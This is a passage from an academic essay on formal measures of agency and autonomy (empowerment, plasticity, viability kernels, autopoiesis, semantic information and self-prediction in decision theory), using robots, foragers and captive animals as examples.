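| Four different results | Each action 1/4 of the time | $\log_2 4=2$ bits |
| Three different results (two actions do the same thing) | Each result 1/3 of the time | $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits |
| One result | Any | 0 bits |

The middle row shows why the measure takes the maximum over different mixes of actions. Choosing the four actions equally often would produce the shared result half the time and give only 1.5 bits. The best mix uses the two duplicate actions less often, so a second way to get the same result adds nothing. Unreliable actions lower the score. An agent whose two actions each have the intended result nine times in ten has 0.53 bits, the same as the lamp with the loose contact.

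Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent that can move in four directions or stay put on an unlimited grid. It can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61\approx5.93$ bits. A fixed box gets in the agent's way, so empowerment is slightly lower on nearby squares. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can bring about about 220 combinations of its position and the box's. But if the agent can't see the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere.

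Empowerment thus handles near-identical options without a separate measure of similarity. A blue car and a red car count as two options only if the agent can tell the colours apart. But empowerment leaves out everything the agent affects without noticing. It also ignores the quality of options, so over one step, three distinguishable poisoned pools count as much as three clean ones. A longer horizon partly corrects this. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all actions as having the same effect once an agent is dead. Its empowerment is then zero, so places where it is likely to die get low scores.

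Empowerment has been proposed as a general guide for agents with nothing more specific to do: "everything else being equal, keep your options open." This is sensible advice for an animal, but it doesn't show that an animal with more options governs itself more.

### Influence in the other direction

An agent could have a great deal of influence over its surroundings and take no notice of them. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, therefore define a second quantity, *plasticity*, for how much an agent's observations influence its actions. If the agent acts first and the two sides then take turns, the information flowing from observations to actions is

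$$I(O\to A)=\sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_1,\dots,O_{i-1};A_i\mid A_1,\dots,A_{i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the observations so far add to what the earlier actions reveal about the next action. Plasticity is the largest value of this sum over a chosen class of environments. The full definition also allows the observations and actions to come from different periods, so a researcher could ask how much an animal's observations in its first summer influence its behaviour in its third.

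An agent has zero plasticity if it always does the same thing, follows a fixed sequence, or responds only to its own past actions. The stone and the clock therefore have none. A thermostat in a room that is unpredictably warm or cold gains 1 bit of plasticity at every step.

Formally, agents and environments are the same kind of object, since each is a rule that maps the history so far to the next signal. Their roles can therefore be swapped, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over it. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, each of whom is the other's environment. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can make, so she is more empowered and Bob has more to respond to. Even a highly capable agent has no influence if its environment doesn't respond to its actions.

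The two flows also obey a conservation law. Over a whole history, they add up to the total information that actions and observations share:

$$I(A;O)=I(A\to O)+I(O\to A)$$

For example, suppose an agent and its environment each toss a fair coin and show the result to the other, then each repeats what the other showed. The agent's actions are its own toss followed by the environment's, and its observations are the environment's toss followed by its own. The two sequences share 2 bits, of which one flowed from the agent to the environment and the other from the environment to the agent.

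The sum of the two flows, plasticity and empowerment, can't exceed the amount of information that the actions or the observations can hold, whichever is less. Two binary actions, for example, can hold at most 2 bits. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent can reach this limit with either flow while the other is zero. They conclude that an agent can't maximise both over the same period, though it can alternate between listening and acting.

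They illustrate the conflict with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the light goes on and off at random whatever the mouse does. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, and in the rooms between, it works some of the time. The mouse can learn most about the random process where it has no control, and nothing about it where it has full control.

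However, plasticity and empowerment conflict only near the limit. A stone has neither, and most agents have room to increase both. A mouse that sat in the random room and ignored the light would have no plasticity there either.

### Does agency require both?

Abel and colleagues conjecture that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. This correctly excludes the stone, which has neither, and the clock, which has no plasticity. A foraging animal has both. In other cases, whether a system counts as an agent depends on details of the definition that seem unrelated to agency.

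Any agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because its actions already determine what it will observe. Abel and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the environment could not have turned out differently, and add that a version of the measure based on the agent's limited memory would avoid the problem. But suppose an animal moves between several perfectly predictable valleys and learns a different route to food in each. Its plasticity is zero in every valley, so the maximum across them is also zero. The measure detects the animal's adaptation only if the class of environments includes one in which chance decides which valley the animal is in.

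Empowerment has the reverse problem. Abel and colleagues allow it to be measured either for a single policy or as the maximum over all the policies the agent might follow. If the single policy is deterministic, the observations so far determine the next action. The action then adds no information about what happens next, so the agent's empowerment is zero in every environment. Under the single-policy version, neither a thermostat nor an animal that always does the best thing in each situation is an agent. Under the maximum version, the thermostat is an agent, because a different program could have used the heater to send messages through the temperature of the room.

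### Maximising plasticity

In the first attempt to optimise the new measure, Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, rewarded simulated agents at each step for the information

$$I(S_{t+1};A_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t)$$

which is how much the new state reveals about the next action, given the previous state and action. They then calculated the policy with the highest total reward, giving later steps less weight.

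Their smallest problem has two states and two actions. The agent's choice of action determines where it goes from state 1 but does not affect where it goes from state 0. The policy that maximised plasticity always took action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1, reaching about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. The policy that maximised empowerment randomised its actions in both states.

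The empowerment here is zero because the policy is deterministic, so the example doesn't clearly demonstrate a conflict between responding to the world and controlling it. In state 1 the agent chooses to go to state 0, though the other action would have kept it in state 1. It controls what happens there, but its empowerment is zero because it always makes the same choice. Lucas and Precup also prove that a deterministic policy can always achieve the maximum of their objective. Every problem therefore has an optimal policy with zero empowerment in this sense, whether or not responding and controlling actually conflict.

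The figure of 0.92 bits is also hard to reconcile with the definition. This policy always goes from state 1 to state 0, so the observation that follows state 1 is predictable from the action before it. Under the definition, any process with this property yields at most 0.69 bits per step. The reported figure matches the entropy of a state that the agent occupies a third of the time, which suggests that it leaves out the conditioning on earlier actions. Lucas and Precup acknowledge a different discrepancy, between their reward and the directed-information definition.

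The largest problem is a grid of 35 squares with two rooms. In one room the agent goes wherever it chooses, and in the other every action takes it to a random square. To reach either room it must cross a bridge, and if it misses the bridge, a river carries it along until the episode ends. The trained agent headed for the random room. Each step there gives it an unpredictable new position to respond to, although its responses have no effect on where it goes next.

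An agent that had a sensible use for new information would have no reason to prefer this room. Because plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, the agent was in effect looking for the place where its surroundings could most fully determine its actions, and in this room those surroundings were a random number generator. Plasticity measures how far observations shape behaviour, as Abel and colleagues intended, but it doesn't require that they improve it.

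### Independence or deafness?

Low plasticity does not show that an agent is independent, even though high plasticity can mean that its surroundings dictate what it does. A stone has the lowest plasticity possible. Suppose two robots have never carried out an operator's orders. One has a broken radio. The other receives each order, checks it against its own map and has so far found every order pointless. As long as the orders remain pointless, they have no influence on either robot's actions.

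Taking the maximum over a wider class of environments distinguishes the two robots. If some environments include sensible orders, the second robot will carry them out, so its plasticity becomes positive while the first robot's stays at zero. This seems right, but it also means that the second robot is easier to influence, because an operator who learns which orders it finds sensible can get it to do many things.

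A third robot might understand every order and refuse them all on principle. Its actions can't be told apart from those of the robot with the broken radio in any class of environments. Abel and colleagues mention that one can measure how much observations affect an agent's internal state, rather than how much they affect its actions. By this standard the third robot is not deaf, because its memory depends on what it heard. But a broken robot with a working tape recorder attached would also count as not deaf, even if nothing on the tape ever reached the part that makes decisions.

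It is more useful to ask which observations influence the agent. A walking robot has high total plasticity whether it responds to the ground and ignores the radio or does the reverse. The total is therefore no more informative than the single score under which the remotely operated robot got credit for moving its own legs. Even separate scores for each source would not be enough, because someone may control a source that looks neutral. For example, a thermostat responds only to temperature, but anyone can turn off the heater by warming the thermostat with a hair dryer.

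### Many actions and one master

Suppose the remotely operated robot can carry out 20 tasks, all with distinguishable results. Its menu contains 20 options and its empowerment is $\log_2 20\approx4.3$ bits. Both figures are the same whether the robot or the operator chooses the task. Capdepuy had already noted that, in empowerment, "the actual controller of the agent is not considered", a過passage that Abel and colleagues quote.

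If the robot always obeys, an operator with 20 different orders has the same 4.3 bits of influence over the results. Teaching the robot another 20 tasks, with an order for each, raises its empowerment by 1 bit, but only the operator can use the increase. If the operator could give only two orders, the operator's influence would fall to 1 bit and the robot's empowerment would not change.

Rankings of menus have the same gap, because they assume that the agent will do the choosing. Foster shows how much depends on this by imagining that a mortal enemy picks from the menu instead, in which case extra options can only make the agent worse off. Foster also describes Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher although she would have preferred civil engineering. Society may have removed engineering from her options, a local chieftain may have pressed his own preferences on her, or an official may have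 made the choice for her. Counting options detects only the first kind of interference, since in the other two cases her menu can be as long as anyone's. Sen assigns such cases to the "process aspect" of freedom, as opposed to the "opportunity aspect" that menus measure.

Empowerment can instead be calculated only for the policy the robot actually follows. The obedient robot then scores zero, because its actions can be predicted from its orders. But a wild animal that reliably goes wherever it senses food also scores zero, while the robot would score the full 4.3 bits if it ignored the operator and picked tasks by rolling a 20-sided die.

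Garrabrant's approach at least makes clear that the dispute is over $P$, the set of policies that the robot could follow. If its makers wired obedience in, $P$ contains only "do whatever the operator orders". Under the commenter's amendment, this robot knows its orders, because its one policy responds differently to each of them, but it is not free, because it has no other policy to choose. The answer is less clear for a robot that is physically able to refuse but has never wanted to. Whether refusing belongs in $P$ depends on whether we may imagine the robot having different motives.

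## Does autonomy consist in keeping oneself in existence?

The obedient robot loses nothing whether it obeys or refuses, whereas an animal that stops looking for food dies. Several theories of autonomy start from this difference. In these theories, a system governs itself if its own activity keeps it in existence, because it then has a goal that nobody else gave it. The theories use the idea of *viability*, which means that a system stays within the states in which it continues to exist.

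### From essential variables to the viability kernel

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in *Design for a Brain* (1952), described an animal's survival as keeping each of its *essential variables*, such as body temperature and blood sugar, within certain limits. He built a machine, the homeostat, to show how a system could stay within such limits without having the right settings in advance. Whenever one of its variables went outside its limits, the machine changed its settings at random until it reached ones that held the variables steady.

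Being within the limits now does not guarantee that an animal can stay there. It may have plenty of energy but be too far from food. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's *viability kernel* takes this into account. It is the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system within its limits for ever. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, gives a procedure for finding it when there are finitely many states. Start with the set $K$ of all safe states, and keep a state only if some available action is certain to lead to another state in $K$:

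$$\mathcal{V}(K)=\{s\in K : s \text{ is safe, and } \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq K \text{ for some available action } a\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ is the set of states that could follow if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. Repeating this step until no more states drop out leaves the kernel.

For example, suppose an animal lives on a line of four places with food at one end. Its state consists of its energy $e$ and its distance $d$ from the food, each at most 3. At each step it first eats if it is at the food, which restores its energy to 3. It then moves one place or stays put, and loses one unit of energy either way. It dies when its energy reaches 0. The animal is alive in twelve states, and the table shows when the procedure removes each one.

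| | $d=0$ | $d=1$ | $d=2$ | $d=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e=3$ | stays | stays | stays | round 3 |
| $e=2$ | stays | stays | round 2 | round 2 |
| $e=1$ | stays | round 1 | round 1 | round 1 |

An animal with one unit of energy that is not at the food will die at the next step whatever it does, so round 1 removes those three states. An animal with two units can survive only if it is at the food or one place away, so round 2 removes the other states with two units. Round 3 removes the state with full energy three places away, because even the animal's best move leads to a state that round 2 removed. Round 4 changes nothing. The six remaining states are exactly those with $e>d$.

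The kernel also shows how much choice the animal has. If it is away from the food and $e$ is just one more than $d$, its only safe move is towards the food. If it has three units of energy and is one place away from the food, it can also safely wait for a step.

However, the kernel describes only what the animal could do. Suppose an animal always walks away from the food until it has one unit of energy left, and then turns back. It dies from every starting state, although the kernel still contains six states. A test of whether an animal maintains itself must therefore use the policy it actually follows.

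Tsiokos calculated kernels for a simulated agent that moves around a ring and suffers random damage. The agent's actions, including repairs, use up a limited budget. The kernel had 64 states when the agent could repair itself and none when it could not. This comparison counted a state as safe if the budget was at least 1, whether or not the agent was damaged, so without repair no policy could guarantee that the budget would stay at 1 or above.

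Tsiokos treats a non-empty kernel as evidence that a lasting agent exists, and measures the agent's influence separately by its empowerment. The two can vary independently. Switching off a feature that made the order of the agent's moves matter left the kernel at 64 states but reduced median two-step empowerment from 1.66 to 1.12 bits.

Another experiment varied the probability of damage from 0 to 0.7 and the number of units each repair uses from 0 to 7, this time counting only undamaged states as safe. The kernel ranged from 56 states to none. Tsiokos describes it as collapsing as noise increases and repair uses more units. But under the definition, the kernel depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how probable they are. A 10% chance of damage should therefore give the same kernel as a 70% chance, and noise can change the kernel only when the probability of damage rises above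 0.

This strictness makes the kernel hard to apply to real animals. If there is any chance that a meal fails to restore the animal on the line, its kernel is empty, because a long enough run of failures would kill it. Every real animal could have a fatal accident, so none has a state from which survival is certain. By contrast, the stone doesn't need to act or replenish anything to persist, so on any timescale too short for it to crumble, every state in which it is whole belongs to its kernel.

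### Systems that produce themselves

A stone lasts without doing anything, so a criterion of autonomy has to consider what keeps a system going as well as whether it lasts. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela addressed this with their theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A living cell is a network of chemical reactions that makes its own parts, including the membrane that holds the reactions together. If the reactions stop, the cell falls apart. Enactivism, which explains cognition through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings, took its idea of autonomy from this theory. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) point out that enactivists have since extended the theory, and perhaps departed from it.

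One extension is Ezequiel Di Paolo's concept of *adaptivity*. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a cell either still produces itself or does not, so it does not account for why one living state is worse for the cell than another. An adaptive system, at least when near the edge of viability, distinguishes changes that move it towards the edge from changes that move it away, and acts to reverse the dangerous ones.

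The animal on the line shows what adaptivity adds to self-maintenance. One animal alternates between leaving the food and returning to it, whatever its energy. It eats at every second step, and lives for ever if each meal restores three units of energy. A second animal leaves only if it has enough energy to get back. With three-unit meals, the two may behave identically. If meals shrink to two units, the first leaves with two, has one left after stepping away, and dies on the way back. The second stays at the food and survives. Both maintained themselves before the change, but only the second was adaptive.

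Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, combine these ideas into three conditions that any agent must meet:

- *Individuality*: the system itself, and not an observer, distinguishes it from its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates this activity according to norms, so that it can succeed or fail.

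In their full definition, an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby contributes to sustaining itself.

The individuality condition excludes most machines. An observer can call a desk, a lamp and a pen a "workplace", but nothing about these objects makes them a unit. A clock's parts are joined together, but which of them belong to it "as a clock" depends on someone's interest in telling the time. Barandiaran and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas to show that identity cannot always depend on an observer. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, and so on. The argument establishes that some individuals exist without being marked off by anyone, but the claim that these are the systems that maintain themselves needs the separate argument from autopoiesis.

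Asymmetry is harder to define. One proposal is that an agent supplies the energy for its actions. But a gliding bird that steers with slight movements of its wings seems to be acting, even though the wind supplies most of the energy. A Parkinson's tremor raises the opposite problem, since the person's own muscles supply the energy for a movement the person is not making on purpose. Another proposal is to use statistical measures of influence, such as Seth's, but Barandiaran and colleagues object that agents may not meet the assumptions behind them. Their final definition instead requires the agent to regulate its coupling with the environment, as the bird does by tilting its wings, which changes how the wind moves it.

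A stone regulates nothing. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, but its existence does not depend on that temperature, and someone else chose the setting. The remotely operated robot moves skilfully, but Barandiaran and colleagues note that people usually call robots agents because their parts move as a unit and they perform well by standards that a designer or observer finds useful. The foraging animal meets all three conditions. A protocell, a primitive forerunner of the living cell, might also meet them, since the definition does not require an agent to be alive.

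López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that persistence alone does not make something an agent, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats can also display stable behaviour. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates, from within, the structures that channel its own processes while matter and energy pass through it. A cell does this when it replaces its enzymes and membrane, whereas a candle flame melts the wax that feeds it but does not make its own wick. On their account, an agent must also change how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen, so a cell that only rebuilt itself would be autonomous without being an agent.

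López-Díaz and Gershenson group *Defining Agency* with Ashby's work as accounts that identify agency with adaptive self-stabilisation. The objection that persistence is too easy to achieve applies better to Ashby, because *Defining Agency* has an individuality condition that already excludes the thermostat. The requirement of anticipation may not separate López-Díaz and Gershenson's account much from *Defining Agency* either. An adaptive system, as Di Paolo defines it, already responds to where its state is heading before that state reaches the limit of viability.

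### Information that keeps a system alive

The enactive conditions are stated in words, and judging whether a system meets them takes a good deal of interpretation. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a measure, calculable for any physical system, of how much the system's information about its environment contributes to its continued existence.

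The calculation starts with a *viability function*, a number that represents how far the system still exists at a later time $\tau$. They choose the negative of its entropy:

$$V=-H(X_\tau)$$

where $X_\tau$ is the system's state at that time. The reason is that there are usually few ways for a system to be intact and very many ways for it to be broken. By one estimate that they cite, there are about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ times as many ways to arrange the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium as there are arrangements that make a living one. If a system's entropy is high, it is probably not in one of the few intact states. The reverse does not follow. A frozen corpse may have low entropy, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can keep its entropy low without keeping its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

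The next step is to *scramble* what the system knows. In reality, the states of system and environment at the start have some joint distribution $p(x_0,y_0)$. Scrambling replaces it with $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$, in which each has the same states as often as before but neither carries any information about the other. Both versions then run forward under the same laws until time $\tau$. The *value of information* is the viability that scrambling destroys:

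$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}}-V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with stones, hurricanes and birds. If someone swaps stones between fields, the stones are no more likely to have crumbled a year later, so their information has almost no value. A hurricane is more like an animal than a stone in that it needs a constant flow of energy, from warm sea to cool air. But a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea under cool air will be in much the same condition an hour later, because it depends on the kind of place it is in and not on a detailed match between its state and its surroundings. A bird that has hidden food for the winter does depend on such a match. In a different part of the forest its memories would be useless, and it would be more likely to die within the year.

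Scrambling all the information shows how much it contributes to viability, but not which parts of it matter. Suppose food is in one of two places and an animal knows which, but also has 1,000 bits of information that make no difference to its survival. To find the 1 useful bit, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the information partially, by merging some states of the environment so that the system can no longer tell them apart. Among the partial scramblings that leave viability unchanged, they look for the one that preserves the least mutual information. The amount it preserves is the system's *semantic information*.

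They worked this out for a simulated agent in the middle of a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent knows where, which gives it $\log_2 5\approx2.32$ bits. It moves towards the place it has in memory and eats if it comes within one place of the food. If the food is in one of the three middle places, the agent can eat without moving, so it only needs to know whether the food is in the middle three, at the left end or at the right end. These cases have probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which give an entropy of 1.37 bits. About 59% of the agent's information is therefore semantic.

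The result reflects this particular agent more than the problem it faces. An agent that went right unless the food was at the far left would also find the food every time, using only 0.72 bits. The simulated agent needs more because, once places are merged, it heads for one of them at random. A better design can therefore reduce a system's semantic information without making it less able to survive.

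The value of information also differs from its amount. For the agent in the row, scrambling everything lowers viability by 22.1 bits, about 9.5 times the information lost. The ratio matters because acquiring a bit takes at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of work, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose one of two places holds a hamburger that supplies a million joules, and a system has time to visit only one place. Knowing which place to visit gains it half a million joules on average. At room temperature, that is about $10^{26}$ times the minimum work needed to acquire the bit.

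One can also scramble the new information that flows from environment to agent, added up over time, rather than what the system knows at the start. Bertschinger and colleagues' $A^*$ does not count this flow, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert count whatever part of it helps keep the system in existence. The foraging animal discussed earlier, which follows signs of food and flees from shadows, therefore no longer loses credit for depending on its surroundings.

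Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest grading a system's autonomous agency by its semantic information, but leave open which of their measures to use. Two of the measures differ in a variant of their simulation where the agent uses its knowledge to move away from the food. The value of its information is negative, but the amount of semantic information cannot be negative, because it includes every bit that affects viability, whether by raising or lowering it. If autonomy were measured by the amount, a system could score highly by reliably destroying itself. Using the value avoids this, and also gives low scores to the stone and the hurricane.

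### A forager with a faulty sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a more realistic model of an animal. Their forager moves at constant speed across a flat area where bits of food appear and decay at random. It burns fuel at a fixed rate and dies when the fuel runs out. When it detects food within a radius $R$, it turns and heads straight for it, and it collects any food within a smaller radius $r$. They measured its viability by its expected lifetime.

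They scrambled the forager's information by making its sensor inaccurate. At noise level $\eta$, which ranges from 0 to 1, the direction it turns in may be wrong by any angle up to $180\eta$ degrees either way. Each detection supplies $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits about the direction of the food. They simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

Small errors hardly mattered, because the forager still passed close enough to collect the food. Beyond a certain level of noise, it began to miss food at the edge of its range, and its expected lifetime fell sharply. Simple geometry gives this level:

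$$\eta_c=\frac{1}{\pi}\sin^{-1}\frac{r}{R}$$

In the simulations, $R$ was four times $r$, so the critical error is about 14.5 degrees and the forager needs about 3.6 bits per detection. Sowinski and colleagues call this amount the *semantic threshold*. Each additional bit extended the forager's life most near the threshold. The threshold was the same at different speeds and for four ways of searching, including random wandering.

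Strictly, the information above the threshold is still of some use. A forager that sets off at a slight angle travels a little further before it can collect the food, which by their formula shortens its lifetime by up to about 4%. The original definition requires viability to stay exactly the same, so every bit would be semantic, and a perfect sensor supplies infinitely many. To get a finite answer, someone has to decide how much lost lifetime is negligible.

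The threshold also does not show how much information the forager needs to stay alive. The formula contains only the two radii, so it gives the point at which the forager starts to miss food, and how much a miss matters depends on how much other food there is. Sowinski and colleagues also work out the expected lifetime of a forager whose sensor gives completely random directions:

$$V_{\text{blind}}=\frac{s_0/\mu}{1-v/v^*}$$

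Here $s_0$ is the blind forager's initial fuel, $\mu$ the rate at which it burns fuel, $v$ its speed, and $v^*$ the speed at which the food it finds by accident would replace all the fuel it burns. With half a tank and $v$ at 40% of $v^*$, the forager lives for 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts. At 90% it lives for five times as long as a full tank lasts, and as its speed approaches $v^*$ its expected lifetime grows without limit. More food has the same effect as more speed, because it lowers $v^*$. Where food is plentiful enough, a forager can live almost indefinitely without any information about where the food is.

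### Who chooses what counts as survival?

Viability is supposed to be the system's own goal, yet a researcher writes down the viability function. Sowinski and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, call viability "endogenously defined", meaning that it comes from the system and its surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe the function as "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". An observer who can choose any function could make almost any system appear to maintain itself, just as almost any behaviour fits some goal.

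Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that a viability function, unlike an ordinary goal, has to make sense for every physical system, including rocks and galaxies. This limits the observer's freedom, since nobody can tailor the function to one animal. They add that achieving anything else almost always requires continuing to exist, and that it may be possible to derive the function from the system's own dynamics. If someone did derive it this way, that would answer the objection completely. At present, the universal function they use is negative entropy, which does not distinguish staying alive from turning into some other orderly thing. The forager's lifetime is a more sensible function, but it depends on deciding when the forager counts as dead.

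Researchers also choose the timescale. The bird's memory of its stores is valuable over a year but has almost no value over an hour, because the bird would not starve that quickly without them. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest timescales from a tenth of a second to a hundred years. They propose choosing the timescale and the boundary of the system to maximise the measure, but this raises other problems.

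Replacing the forager's expected lifetime with its median lifetime, or with another percentile, did not change the shape of the results. But all of these measure how long the forager lives. Counting its offspring instead could change which information is valuable, especially if reproducing shortens its life.

### Goals worth dying for

Animals sometimes die defending their young, and people die for causes. Suppose a parent sees a predator approaching the nest, attacks it and is killed. The parent would have survived if it had not known where the predator was, so its information has negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret negative value to mean that a system misrepresents the world or acts pathologically, but the parent saw the predator correctly and did what it was trying to do.

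One reply is to enlarge the system to include the parent's young, or the whole family line, so that the parent's attack helps to maintain it. This may explain well why the behaviour evolved, but it attributes the autonomy to the family instead of the animal. It also does not account for the autonomy of a childless person who dies to protect strangers.

Another reply is to broaden what the agent maintains. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and covers, among other forms, sensorimotor autonomy, which concerns patterns of perceiving and acting. A person might then maintain habits, commitments or a way of life, and might give up biological survival to preserve them. This is more plausible for humans than treating every sacrifice as a malfunction. But it needs limits, because an observer could describe any consistent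 behaviour as maintaining some way of life. Addiction is also a problem for this reply, because it is a habit that people maintain very effectively and a standard example of failing to govern oneself.

The need to survive also leaves most choices open. The philosopher Nathaniel Barrett argues that the norms enactivists explicitly define are purely negative. They rule out whatever would end the system, but they don't favour any of the remaining possibilities. Avoiding death may determine almost everything a nearly starving animal does, but it determines very little of what a well-fed one does, so something else must explain how the well-fed animal chooses.

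### Agents with nothing to maintain

Viability criteria deny autonomy to many artificial agents, however capable, because nothing these agents do keeps them in existence. A chess program's file, for example, stays on the disk even if the program loses every game.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its standards of success come from the agent. A program that learns by comparing its answers with labels supplied by people meets neither condition while learning. Reinforcement learning comes closer, because the agent acts and learns from the feedback, but a designer usually decides what to reward. In the enactive view, an organism's standards are its own because its continued existence depends on meeting them.

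A defender of viability can accept that such programs are not autonomous, since a system can be skilled without governing itself. Excluding all artificial systems would be more worrying, but neither Kolchinsky and Wolpert nor Barandiaran and colleagues restrict their definitions to living things.

The two approaches may disagree about which machines qualify. A robot that has to find sockets and recharge itself before its battery runs out could qualify under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's approach. Its information about sockets has a high value if losing power counts as ceasing to exist, and they deliberately ignore how a system originated. The robot falls short of López-Díaz and Gershenson's standard because it recharges its battery but does not make the battery, motors or casing. Their standard is stricter, but it also has a better claim to describe self-production.

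Neither a battery nor a socket makes the robot's other goals its own. A robot ordered to inspect a pipeline has to stay charged to do it. It may avoid danger and look for power as carefully as an animal looks for food, entirely for the sake of the inspection. Its information would have the same value if it were instead inspecting the pipeline to pay for its electricity. The measure shows that the robot uses what it knows to stay in existence, but not its purpose in doing so.

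### The well-kept captive

If autonomy is viability, good care makes a captive animal more autonomous, even though someone else decides where it lives, when it eats and whether it breeds. Suppose a keeper brings food to the animal on the line wherever it is. All twelve living states are then in its kernel, compared with six when it has to walk to the food.

One could instead require the animal to be safe whatever the keeper does. The kernel is then empty, because the keeper can stop bringing food and the animal has no other way to get any. This correctly reflects the captive's dependence. But a wild animal also starves if the rain fails for long enough, so its kernel is empty too if the calculation includes every possible drought. To distinguish the two animals, someone has to include the keeper's possible decisions and leave out possible changes in the weather. The calculation gives no reason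 for this choice, which rests on the fact that the keeper is another agent, who can use the food to get the animal to do things.

The value of information seems to suit the captive's case better. If food always arrives, the animal needs to know very little, and scrambling its information does almost no harm. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also mention that one could measure information flowing from a system to its environment. Their example is a person with an artificial pancreas, a device that helps to keep the person alive by monitoring blood sugar and delivering insulin. Similarly, if a keeper notices when the captive is hungry or ill and acts on it, the keeper holds much of the information that keeps the animal alive.

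However, a free animal in a rich meadow scores as low as the captive. It is like the blind forager in a world full of food, which does well without knowing anything. The score is low whenever life is easy, whether or not anyone controls the animal. The artificial pancreas also shows that relying on observations made by someone or something else need not reduce self-government. Most people who use the device would presumably say it leaves them freer to live as they choose.

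The result reverses if the keeper makes food depend on obedience. Suppose the keeper tosses a coin to choose between two tricks, signals the choice, and feeds the animal only if it performs the right one. Each signal carries 1 bit that the animal needs in order to eat. Scrambling the signals would make it perform the wrong trick half the time, and it might starve. The animal now has valuable semantic information, and its score is high because it has to obey. The same would happen to the remotely operated robot if its operator scrapped robots that disobeyed, because it would then need the information in its orders to survive.

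Enactivists can reply that the captive is still autonomous in their sense. It digests its own food, heals its own wounds and walks to the bowl because it is hungry. Barandiaran and colleagues note that no agent's identity arises in isolation, and that every agent relies on a web of relations to develop and survive. If dependence on others ruled out autonomy, no infant or social animal would be autonomous. This position is consistent, but it makes enactive autonomy compatible with almost complete external control. The animal's stake in its own survival even makes such control easier, since it gives a trainer a way to reward or threaten the animal.

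A prisoner on hunger strike accepts a risk of death so that the authorities cannot use food to secure obedience. The striker does worse than a prisoner who eats and complies, whether measured by the viability kernel or by the value of information. A viability theory can count the strike as self-government only if it includes the prisoner's commitments in what the prisoner maintains, and it then needs a criterion for which commitments are the prisoner's own.

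## Can a choice be free if it can be predicted?

Guards may be certain that a prisoner on hunger strike will refuse his next meal. If they are right, his refusal scores zero on every measure computed from a record of his behaviour, as does any act that is certain in advance. Yet the refusal looks like a clear case of self-government.

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, does not treat the agent's own act as one of the uncertain facts. In the standard version, which goes back to Leonard Savage, an agent has probabilities for *states*, the facts she does not control, and uses them to work out how good each act would be:

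$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Here $U(a,s)$ is the value to her of doing $a$ in state $s$. The formula contains no probability for the act, which is up to her. Some philosophers infer that she cannot predict her own act, and others that she must regard it as independent of its usual causes.

### Betting on one's own acts

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that a person who is deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between. Other people may assign probabilities to what she will do, and she may assign them to choices she will face next week. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues that probabilities for present options are either useless in deliberation or make the principles of rational choice empty, but he does not say that they are contradictory in themselves.

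The main argument relies on measuring probabilities by bets. If someone thinks 90 is a fair price for a bet that pays 200, her *betting rate* is 90/200, so her probability of winning is 0.45. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument using bets on the agent's less attractive option. Suppose she can walk to work, which is worth 10 to her, or take the bus, which is worth 6. One bet costs 10 and pays 15 if she takes the bus. The profit of 5 makes the bus worth 11, so she should accept the bet and ride. Another bet costs 4 and pays 6. It has the same ratio of price to prize, but the profit of 2 makes the bus worth only 8, so she should refuse. Whether she should accept depends on the profit, not the ratio. She therefore has no betting rate for taking the bus and, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability either.

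Levi considers a bet on the better option. Let it cost $C$ and pay $S$ if she walks.

| | Accept the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | $10+S-C$ | $10$ |
| Take the bus | $6-C$ | $6$ |

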